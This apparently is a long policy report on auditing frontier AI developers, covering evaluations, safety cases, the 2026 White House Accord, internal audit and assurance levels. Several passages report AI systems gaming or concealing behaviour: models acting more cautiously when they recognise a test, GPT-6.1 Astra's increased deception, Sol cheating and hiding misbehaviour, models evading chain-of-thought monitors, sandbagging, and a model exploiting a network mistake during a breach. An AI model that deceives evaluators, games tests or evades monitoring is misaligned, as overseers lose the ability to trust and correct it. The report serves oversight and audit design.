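Evaluators who spoke to NPR in September described similar limits in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said it was very difficult to ensure that results were informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University, said that results vary more as testers move from a single model to a system and then to several agents. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, said it was hard to tell at any given time whether evaluations were sufficient.

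Stosz and Mallen saw some value in the tests. Stosz said evaluation results were among the industry's best evidence about safety. Mallen thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

A clean result is even weaker evidence when evaluators have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and received four, according to NPR. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An auditor could easily verify how long the evaluators had, which would help readers decide how much to trust the result.

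### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. In August 2026, Transluce published a study of a closely related effect. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the researchers gave leading models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. When the request appeared to come from an AI company employee, the models tended to give more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning. The effects were small on average, and the study did not directly measure whether models recognised a test. But AI company employees run many of the tests, so the results may look slightly better than what the public gets.

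The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this was no longer visible in newer models. An evaluator who searches the reasoning for signs of recognition could therefore find fewer even if the effect had not changed.

Tests can underestimate how often a model misbehaves if the model recognises them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary runs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. In 1,000 tests, it would fail to recognise about 100 and misbehave in about one of those. The evaluator would report a rate of 0.1% and predict 100 failures in 100,000 real runs, but the company would see about 1,000.

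The problem of models recognising evaluations seems to be growing. In its November report on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI stated that the model showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra had. The AI blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the earlier model already recognised many tests, sometimes without writing that it had. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching.

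Bad test results are still useful evidence about a model's safety. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the planned September release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found more deception than in its predecessor. If a model deceives people even when it may suspect a test, developers have little reason to expect it to behave better when unobserved. A good result is harder to interpret, since the model might be well behaved or might have recognised the test.

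Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. An auditor could do this by reading a random selection of real conversations, with protections for users' privacy. Steinhardt was not convinced, because this method does not reveal new problems before they happen. Real conversations are much better evidence of how a model behaves in everyday use, but they are available only after the release that the auditor may have wanted to judge.

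### What happens when companies aim at a measure

When a test result decides whether a company may release a product, the company has a reason to improve the result in the easiest way it can. People often call this Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once it is a target. A developer that trains its model on questions similar to those in a safety test may raise the score without making the model safer in other situations. This can happen without bad intentions, because engineers naturally work on whatever is blocking a release.

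Brundage and colleagues want to protect audit criteria against gaming. This is hard to reconcile with the accounting rule that people who rely on a report must be able to see its criteria. One compromise is to publish what a test measures and the result needed to pass, but keep the questions secret and replace them regularly.

Many developers monitor a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, but training can make this measure unreliable. If training penalises a model for writing that it intends to cheat, the model may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to cheat without writing about it. The monitor would show the same improvement in both cases.

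METR found that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but took some comfort from how openly it did so, reasoning that OpenAI's monitoring would probably detect worse tendencies too. METR might become more worried if future models showed far fewer such signs, because those models might have learned to evade detection. It thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot settle this, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

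### Whether procedure is worth auditing

If effectiveness is hard to measure and risk is harder, auditors will tend to focus on procedure. Critics object that this rewards paperwork. A company can hire people to complete registers and collect signatures much more cheaply than it can solve a difficult safety problem, and the auditor's report may look the same either way. Birchall, for example, could keep perfect records of its undemanding tests. Brundage and colleagues favour audits but warn that they could become a "checkbox exercise". Chiodo says that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, because they mainly need access to people.

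Procedural failures can themselves cause harm, and auditors can look for them now. OpenAI's September breach began with a mistake in network settings. An auditor can look for such a mistake without a theory of how models form goals. Comparing the settings with an approved list, or running a connection test like Ashdown's, might have revealed the mistake before the model found it.

Another example comes from *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a second-hand account posted on the community site Skool. According to the post, OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that some training runs had accidentally used models' chains of thought to calculate rewards, contrary to its policy. The post adds that OpenAI saw no clear signs that the affected models had become harder to monitor. An auditor could check for this kind of failure by examining what data the reward program received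 in each run.

Procedures also produce much of the evidence for judging effectiveness. METR based its cautious reassurance about Sol on three OpenAI practices: not training against the chain of thought, extensively monitoring internal use, and sharing incidents with METR. An auditor could check all three. If OpenAI had quietly dropped one, METR's conclusion would have had less support, even if Sol's test scores had stayed the same.

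The reply is convincing for controls with a clear link to a known failure. It does not justify controls that only produce paperwork, and it does not help with dangers that no control yet addresses. Auditors could reduce the paperwork problem by naming the failure each control should prevent and, where possible, testing whether the control works. For OpenAI's pause rule, an auditor could stage a harmless imitation of a security breach without warning the response team, then check whether the monitoring detected it and how long the team took to pause the run. This would still show little about breaches unlike the imitation.

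### Safety cases as a different object to audit

In a safety case, the developer has to explain why its controls should be enough, whereas a list of controls leaves the reader to work this out. METR's sample framework requires a safety case for some models used internally. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies the term to any structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces its use to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. A safety case therefore directly addresses whether the risk is acceptable, while most audits of controls assess only procedure or effectiveness.

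On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for using safety cases earlier, during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

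The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks and should keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning. They should attack their own test environments to find gaps and keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that would block further progress.

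An auditor could fairly easily turn some of these guidelines into criteria. To check whether records are tamper-proof, for example, the auditor could try to change one. An auditor could also check the threshold for recognising tests once a developer had given it a number and a method of measurement. The guidelines also recommend monitoring with high recall, which means catching a large share of misaligned actions. Nobody knows how many of these actions a monitor has missed, so an auditor could measure recall only on planted or previously known cases.

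Suppose Ashdown writes a safety case for continuing a training run. Its main claim is that the run does not pose an unacceptable risk of the model attacking outside systems. Four further claims support it:

| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | What an auditor could confirm | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reach the internet | Network settings; attempts by other models to escape | The settings match the design, and all the recorded attempts failed | Whether a more capable model would find a way out |
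| Staff would stop an escape in time | Alert times; drills; replays | Staff met the time limits, and the monitor caught the planted cases | Whether the monitor would detect unfamiliar behaviour |
| Training does not reward escape | Reviews of training tasks; settings of the graders | The reviews took place, and graders could not see the model's reasoning | Whether reviewers missed a task that rewards escape |
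| The model does not try to escape | Behaviour tests; rates of test recognition | Ashdown reported the results accurately | Whether the model recognised tests without showing it |

The auditor would then have to examine the argument that connects these claims. Ashdown might have left out contrary evidence, assumed that two safeguards could not fail together, or supported several claims with the same weak test. This is closer to reviewing a scientific paper than to checking payment forms, and it takes expertise in both the technology and how safety arguments go wrong.

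The safety claims that outside assessors check can depend closely on each other. Apollo Research, one of the outside organisations now assessing OpenAI's models, is to assess four claims about *subversion*, meaning covert work by a model against its developer's intentions, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If the last claim is false, finding no attempts during internal use is much weaker evidence that there were none. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests therefore bears on more than one of the claims.

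After reviewing a safety case, an auditor could reasonably conclude that the developer reported its evidence accurately and that the controls it cites were operating, and could report finding no unsupported step in the argument. The auditor could also conclude that the case does not justify its main claim, which may be the most useful result. But current evidence would rarely let an auditor state with reasonable assurance that a frontier model is safe enough. Even an accurate estimate of the risk would not settle how much risk is acceptable, and an auditor has no particular authority to decide that for the people who might be harmed.

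OpenAI's September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a safety case that follows them would not support releasing the model or using it inside the company. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. It also acknowledged that it could not yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it relied heavily on security and isolation during research. A safety case for training that accounts for this limit would have to rest mainly on containment, which auditors can test more directly than a model's alignment.

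Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and expire when any of them no longer holds. A model in training changes continually, so an auditor's report on Ashdown's case would need to name the version examined and how much further training the report covers. If the model then became much better at hacking, Ashdown would need to repeat the escape tests before relying on the old conclusion.

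## Who checks the controls, and how much each check can establish

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement on how AI developers should check their safety controls. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

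### Four layers on one page

Under the text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, each company commits to four layers:

1. *Controls in the operating teams.* The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
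2. *An internal team.* This team ensures that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems.
3. *An outside auditor or evaluator.* An independent organisation assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. *An independent board committee.* The committee oversees the other three layers, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

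The company decides what its controls are intended to do. If Birchall intends its monitoring to cover only the products it sells, an auditor can confirm that the monitoring works as intended without considering the models staff use internally. The Illinois audit has the same weakness. The promise about hacking is firmer because it describes an outcome, and an incident like the Hugging Face breach would plainly break it.

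The third layer can involve an auditor or an evaluator, who do different jobs. An evaluator could attack Ashdown's monitoring software for a month and report that it withstood the attacks, without checking who at Ashdown can switch it off.

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord also does not define who qualifies to do this work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and might gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but readers can check her point against the Accord's text. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

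Under the accord's text, each company arranges its own checks, although Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies also agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Two weeks before the signing, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release.

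Joint standards carry a legal risk. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. It also notes that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the Accord's principles. Until Congress passes that bill or a similar one, no court can enforce the four layers.

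On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories and set the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its board committee meet. The White House did not announce a shared standard or any completed audit.

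The companies must hire auditors a month before the deadline for settling the standards that the auditors would presumably use. An accountant would normally want to see the criteria before accepting the engagement. The White House also said the external auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", which is much broader than checking whether controls work and much harder to give an opinion on.

In November, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits them to allow some independent testing of their models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta have not signed and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

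### What internal audit adds

Banks, listed companies and public bodies already have a version of the Accord's second layer, called internal audit. Its head, the chief audit executive, proposes an audit plan based on where the largest risks lie. The board approves the plan and receives the findings directly, so the managers under review cannot decide what the auditors examine or who hears about it. In principle, internal auditors can also see any information in the organization, which outsiders rarely can.

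In their December 2025 proposal, Gomez and colleagues found that most of the assurance at frontier developers consisted of ordinary security certificates and outside tests of particular model capabilities. They saw little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to assign responsibility for such checks and report the results to the board or its equivalent, but lets them choose who does the checking.

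The Accord's internal team might be weaker than a true internal audit function. It reports to the board committee, but the Accord does not specify who appoints the team's head or approves its plan. The team must also ensure that the company fixes problems, and if it manages the repairs itself, it will later have to judge its own work. A developer could avoid this by making the operating teams responsible for repairs, which internal audit would then test.

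Gomez and colleagues divide the possible subjects of an internal audit into three levels:

| Level | What the auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities; how reliably filters block harmful outputs | Quickly | High | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, incident response, protection of weights | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
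| Governance | Who can approve, delay or override a decision; how concerns reach the board | Slowly | Low | Low |

A model-level audit gives the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities. But a new jailbreak can make its findings obsolete, few specialists can do it, and it doesn't prevent theft of the model's weights. A governance audit is cheaper and stays accurate for longer, but it cannot show whether a filter works. Gomez and colleagues consider a combination of model, system and governance audits the most resilient form of assurance, though it also costs the most. Since developers already pay outside evaluators to test their models, a new internal audit team would probably add most by starting with systems and governance.

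How quickly findings go out of date also affects how often to audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company could release three between annual audits. A developer could audit its governance once a year, test its systems every few months and review a model whenever it planned a release. It could also automate some checks to run continuously.

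A developer can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the auditing, or put its own chief audit executive in charge of outside specialists. Employees are less of a security risk than an outside firm, but their independence is more doubtful. Gomez and colleagues find the mixed arrangement more flexible, because the company can let permanent staff see its most sensitive material and show each specialist only what the job requires.

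Internal auditors can learn how a control is supposed to work from policies, organisation charts and control designs. To find out whether it does work, they would need incident records, staff interviews, system logs and sometimes the code. An internal audit team that can read only the policies, charts and designs could judge a control's design but not its operating effectiveness.

The main limit of internal audit is that it depends on the board. Gomez and colleagues cite Schuett, who warned in 2024 that auditors would find it hard to stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies. Reporting directly to the board helps little if the founder controls it. Internal reports also normally stay inside the company, so customers and governments cannot rely on them.

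### How a bad finding could disappear

Suppose Ashdown has adopted all four layers. It uses software to monitor the AI agents that help its researchers. In March, an engineer notices that nobody connected a new cluster of computers to the software, so agents have been working there unmonitored for six weeks. Connecting the cluster would interrupt an important training run for two days.

The engineer tells a manager, who decides to wait until the run ends and records the gap as routine maintenance. Nobody has lied, but the finding goes no further than the first layer. The finding would have been harder to stop if software had compared the list of clusters with the list of monitored clusters every week and sent the result straight to internal audit.

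In May, the internal auditors make that comparison themselves and rate the gap as serious. The head of research points out that nothing bad happened and asks them to call it "moderate". At Ashdown, only serious findings go to the board. If the head of research influences the chief audit executive's pay, the finding may well be downgraded and never reach the board. The chief audit executive can more easily refuse if the board sets the pay and approves the ratings.

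The outside auditor arrives in September. Ashdown's contract covers only the products customers use, so the research cluster is out of scope and the auditor issues an accurate, favourable report. Desai warns that customers might mistake narrow findings like these for a broader endorsement. Even if the cluster had been in scope, Ashdown could still have disputed the auditor's finding or pressed for a softer one. The Accord has no procedure for such a dispute.

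Brundage and colleagues propose giving a company a structured chance to correct factual errors in a draft, but no undue influence over the conclusions. An independent mediator would settle disputes over access. If the company withheld records without good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as accountants already may when a client limits their work.

Finally, the board committee receives a long set of papers that describes the gap in an appendix. Management reports that it has connected the cluster. The committee could accept this, or it could ask internal audit to start a harmless test agent on the cluster and see whether the monitoring software raises an alert. The Accord makes the committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes problems, but does not specifically give it the power to stop a training run until they are fixed.

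Even if the committee does everything right, nobody else may learn of the finding, because the Accord does not require the company to tell anyone else. Illinois law will be stricter from 2028. If Ashdown's safety framework promised to monitor all internal agents, the outside auditor would have to describe a material gap in the yearly report, and Ashdown would have to publish a redacted copy.

The four layers can also fail together. If the internal team, the outside auditor and the committee all rely on a list of clusters from the infrastructure team, and that list omits the new cluster, all three will conclude that the monitoring is complete. A second or third check adds much less when it uses the same evidence as the first. The outside auditor could avoid the problem by using the cloud provider's own records, as in the audit of the isolation control.

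### Auditing the company as a whole

A conventional model evaluation would miss something like the research cluster. Brundage and colleagues designed their January 2026 proposal, *frontier AI auditing*, partly to avoid such omissions. Under the proposal, third parties rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They must have deep, secure access to non-public information. The proposal therefore combines the work of an auditor, who confirms whether specific claims are true, such as how much computing power a training run used, with that of an evaluator, who measures or analyses things such as how well a safeguard resists attack.

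It covers developers whose models are at most a year behind the best available and who do not publish their weights. The auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. The social harms go well beyond the catastrophic risks in the California and Illinois laws.

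Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should assess the company as a whole. They call it an *abstraction error* to check one part correctly and then draw the wrong conclusion about the whole, and describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the company's best-known product, while a research model with fewer safeguards runs elsewhere in the company.
- The auditor tests a system, and the company later gives it a new tool or loosens a filter.
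- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when it is part of an agent that carries out long chains of actions.
- The company protects its public service well but leaves the stored weights exposed. A thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor had tested.

To avoid these errors, auditors would study the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance. They would include hardware because records of how a company uses its computers can reveal a model that nobody mentioned. If a company cannot account for a large share of its computing power, it may have poor records or be hiding something.

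The organisation-wide approach is demanding for an auditor because a conclusion about a whole company has to combine very different kinds of evidence. A report on one control can be short and exact, like the opinion on Ashdown's isolation control. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet developed a standard way to combine the evidence, and suggest that researchers might base one on safety cases.

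### Four levels of assurance

Because audits differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a small amount of internal information | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
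| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' internal workings; samples of logs; records of computing use; safety cases; decision records; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules for this model |
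| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | All models and their weights; training data; all relevant staff, decisions and safety communications | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | As for AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography and the absence of a completely new method of evasion | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

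At AAL-1, an auditor who tests one model through an *API* (the connection software uses to send requests to a model) would have no reason to know that Ashdown's unmonitored cluster exists. The auditor could detect dangerous capabilities that appear in standard tests, or an obvious gap between Ashdown's policies and its documents. But claims about how Ashdown manages risk would cover only the audited system.

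An AAL-2 auditor would have records of how Ashdown allocates its computers, and could interview the engineer who noticed the gap. The auditor would find the gap if they sampled the cluster, but otherwise might miss it. AAL-2 is also the first level at which auditors check that the model they tested is the one the company has deployed, and look for *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately performs worse in a test than it could.

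At AAL-3, the auditor would watch Ashdown's training runs and deployments continuously and could examine any system without first negotiating the scope. The auditor would very probably find the cluster, unless Ashdown had tampered with the monitoring equipment or several people had colluded to hide it. AAL-4 is meant to detect even such tampering and collusion. Several separately chosen teams would inspect Ashdown's buildings, test samples of its hardware for tampering and offer rewards to employees who reported hidden computers. Brundage and colleagues compare this level with the verification of arms-control treaties, and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

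The assurance level describes how much a reader can rely on the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 auditor could be highly confident that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

The names are also easy to confuse with accountants' terms. AAL-1 is "limited assurance", but Brundage and colleagues accept that it would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. The single scale combines how closely the auditor looks with how much of the company the auditor covers. The opinion on Ashdown's isolation control does not fit anywhere on it, because the auditor had strong evidence, including records directly from the cloud provider, about a very narrow subject. Readers could compare reports only if each one stated both its scope and its level.

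### Why the proposal starts with the lower levels

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI. They consider it the peak of current practice and say some recent assessments had reached it by January 2026. It also costs the least, and it provides useful evidence that a developer's own tests cannot, because the outside testers have no product to release.

They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. This group might include, for example, any company that had, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. A mistake about such a company could do more damage because its models are the most capable and the least understood, so it makes sense to spend more to avoid one. The most important change from AAL-1 is that the auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence, such as decision records and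 interviews, instead of the company's statements.

Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the first half of 2026 if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets and auditors agreed on standard methods. Some developers have since let evaluators work inside the company, but access alone is not an AAL-2 audit.

They do not claim to know exactly which level each developer needs. They also do not regard AAL-2 as permanently sufficient, because it would miss undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud, and because they expect some future systems to justify the highest levels.

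AAL-3 faces technical and institutional obstacles. Auditors would need *compute accounting*, a systematic record of what a company's computers did, reliable enough to rule out a large hidden training run. This is hard to do well, and auditors at lower levels will mostly have to rely on the company's own figures without verifying them. Someone other than the developer would have to pay for AAL-3 audits, and an oversight body would need the power to inspect them, but no such body exists for frontier AI.

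AAL-4 would also require chips that can prove what they have run, records that nobody can alter unnoticed, and probably government involvement. Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but they called both dates uncertain. They described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing, which makes the dates look optimistic.

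The case for starting low is that nobody could meet a minimum of AAL-3, which would give developers an excuse to do nothing. The risk is that most developers will stop at AAL-1. A company that has paid for three weeks of testing can truthfully announce that it has passed an independent audit, and many readers will not ask about the level. Many of the paper's contributors also work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and might benefit if the market grows. They openly describe what each level cannot detect, which makes the proposal more credible, and a purchaser should look for the same candour in an audit report.

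### What auditors need to see, and what that puts at risk

The higher levels depend on access that developers have good reasons to restrict. Auditors need to test a version of the model without safeguards to establish the worst it could do. For some questions, they also need the weights, a view of the model's internal activity, or permission to train it further. They need incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and interviews to judge the company.

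Every extra person with access adds a risk of theft, leaks or sabotage. Thieves have stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. An auditor who works for several competitors might carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. Privacy rules also restrict access to some training data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information.

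Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards, many of them from industries with similar problems:

- Auditors work on the company's premises or on laptops that the company issues and monitors.
- Only a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies negotiating a merger use similar "clean teams" to study each other's secrets.
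- Different auditors examine different parts of the company, so that no one person sees everything.
- An AI system summarises or analyses documents that are too sensitive to share directly.
- Auditors who misuse information face contractual liability and professional sanctions.

They also want a secure test environment where the auditor could test the model without being able to copy it, and the company could not watch the tests and train its next model to pass them. OpenMined's PySyft software can do something like this. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it using *secure enclaves*, protected areas inside Nvidia chips that keep data hidden while the chip processes it. As of January 2026, they had tried it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

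These safeguards can also make an audit less reliable. An auditor who sees only part of the company is less likely to notice how two problems combine. A summary written by the developer's AI system could omit what the auditor was looking for, so the auditor would want to compare a random sample of summaries with the originals. Company-controlled laptops might let the company see which files interested the auditor.

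Many safety questions can be answered without the most dangerous material, which makes the conflict less severe. Ashdown's auditor rebuilt the test environments and tried the connections without using the model. Access logs, decision records and interviews would be enough to investigate the unmonitored cluster. A leak of these could embarrass a developer but would not let a stranger run its model. Developers therefore have a weak security argument for refusing access to governance records, and a much stronger one for refusing to let copies of their weights off site.

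Cost is a separate objection. A company with revenue above $500 million can afford the fee for an AAL-2 audit, although staff time and any delay to a release may cost more than the fee. Smaller developers would find it harder to afford an audit. Desai worries that expensive assessments would exclude them and leave gaps across the market, and wants the requirements to match the risks. Brundage and colleagues hope automation will reduce the price, but they expect rising stakes may justify spending the savings on more thorough tests.

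A voluntary system also lets the least careful companies avoid the expense. A signatory to the Accord keeps its promise whether it hires an auditor for three weeks or three years. Illinois will require an audit but has not set its depth. Its maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, about the least that Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. A developer that wants to spend as little as possible has no financial reason to choose AAL-2 unless customers, insurers or investors begin to ask for it.

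## Who is competent to audit, and who pays them

Auditing a frontier developer takes two kinds of expertise that few organisations combine. Accounting and certification firms know how to gather evidence, stay independent and review the quality of their own work. Technical evaluators know how models behave and how people attack them. Both groups depend on the developer for access, and often for their fees, so even a competent auditor may have reasons to be lenient with a client.

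### What each profession can do

An evaluator asked to audit Ashdown's isolation control might have tried to break out of the test environment without checking whether the register listed every run. An accountant would have asked for the cloud provider's records, but might not have noticed that a model could reach the internet through the server that supplied software. Either mistake could have led to the wrong opinion.

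| Task in a safety audit | What accountants and certifiers bring | What technical evaluators bring |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Wording that two auditors would apply the same way | Knowledge of which tests are hazardous and which attacks matter |
| Finding missing test runs or models | Independent records to compare with the company's list | Searches of job logs for mislabelled runs |
| Testing a control over a year | Sampling, inspection, rules for counting deviations | Rebuilding environments and repeating technical checks |
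| Testing a model's capabilities | Confirmation that the company reported the results accurately | The tests themselves, and a judgement on whether the model held back |
| Finding out who can overrule a safety decision | Interviews, minutes, reporting lines | An explanation of what the decision meant technically |
| Reviewing a safety case | Checks that the evidence exists and is complete | Judgement on whether the evidence supports the claim |
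| Writing the opinion | Wording that matches the evidence, and a second reviewer | A list of dangers that the work could not rule out |

Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, writes that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. This would be excessive for a narrow audit, such as one of the isolation control, for which an experienced auditor and a network engineer might be enough. It is more reasonable for an audit of a whole company, which might need specialists in training methods, biology, hacking and chip clusters.

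### Ways to combine them

The simplest way to get both kinds of expertise is to put engineers and accountants on one team. An engineer in the interviews can notice when an answer makes no technical sense, and an accountant can ask for the records behind a claim that the engineer would have taken on trust from a colleague. But one organisation then has to recruit, pay and supervise both.

An accountant can instead rely on an outside specialist. Under the IAASB's standard, the accountant must evaluate the specialist's competence and objectivity and remains solely responsible for the conclusion. This works well when the accountant can understand the specialist's result. But an accountant would have little basis for choosing among, for example, METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. If the accountant signed an opinion that depended on one of those estimates, they would be taking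 responsibility for a judgement they could not make.

Two organisations can also do separate work and present it together. The AICPA and AIUC, the company behind a standard for AI agents, have announced an offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with technical testing. The auditors and testers don't have to learn each other's jobs, but someone still has to look for problems that neither report covers.

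Customers usually cannot tell whether an auditor is competent. *Accreditation* addresses this by having an accreditation body check the organisations that issue certificates, which in turn check companies. BSI (2026), a British standards and certification company, announced in March that it had accreditation from American, British and Dutch bodies to certify AI management systems. Individuals can also obtain a credential. PECB (2026) reports that in August the United Kingdom's accreditation service approved PECB's scheme for certifying the people who lead such audits.

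### ISO/IEC 42006

An *AI management system* is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run its work on AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets the requirements for such a system, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that certify it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 as a supplement to its general standard for certifiers. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that certification of AI management was a new market and so needed specific criteria for competence.

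India's accreditation board reproduces many of the requirements in a checklist for applicants, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). Each auditor needs:

- a university education or equivalent professional training;
- at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems;
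- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
- ten days of auditing, or three audits of management systems, within the past five years.

Every member of the audit team must know the basic concepts of AI and the law that applies to it. Other knowledge, such as machine learning, bias and risk assessment, can be spread across the team. The team leader must have taken part in every stage of at least three audits under the supervision of someone experienced in AI management systems. Because few such people existed in 2025, a transition rule lets experience with information-security audits count instead for up to two years after the year of publication.

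The rules on independence are stricter than those on experience. A certifier may not advise a client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name such as "assessment". It may teach a public course only if the information is generic. During an audit, it may point out opportunities for improvement if it does not recommend a particular solution. Under the general standard, a certifier should normally wait two years before certifying a system whose internal audits it carried out.

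ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the client to report, before the audit, any relevant information that it cannot show the certifier, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier decides that it cannot audit adequately without that information, the audit cannot take place until the client arranges access. The White House Accord, by contrast, has no rule for a developer that withholds evidence.

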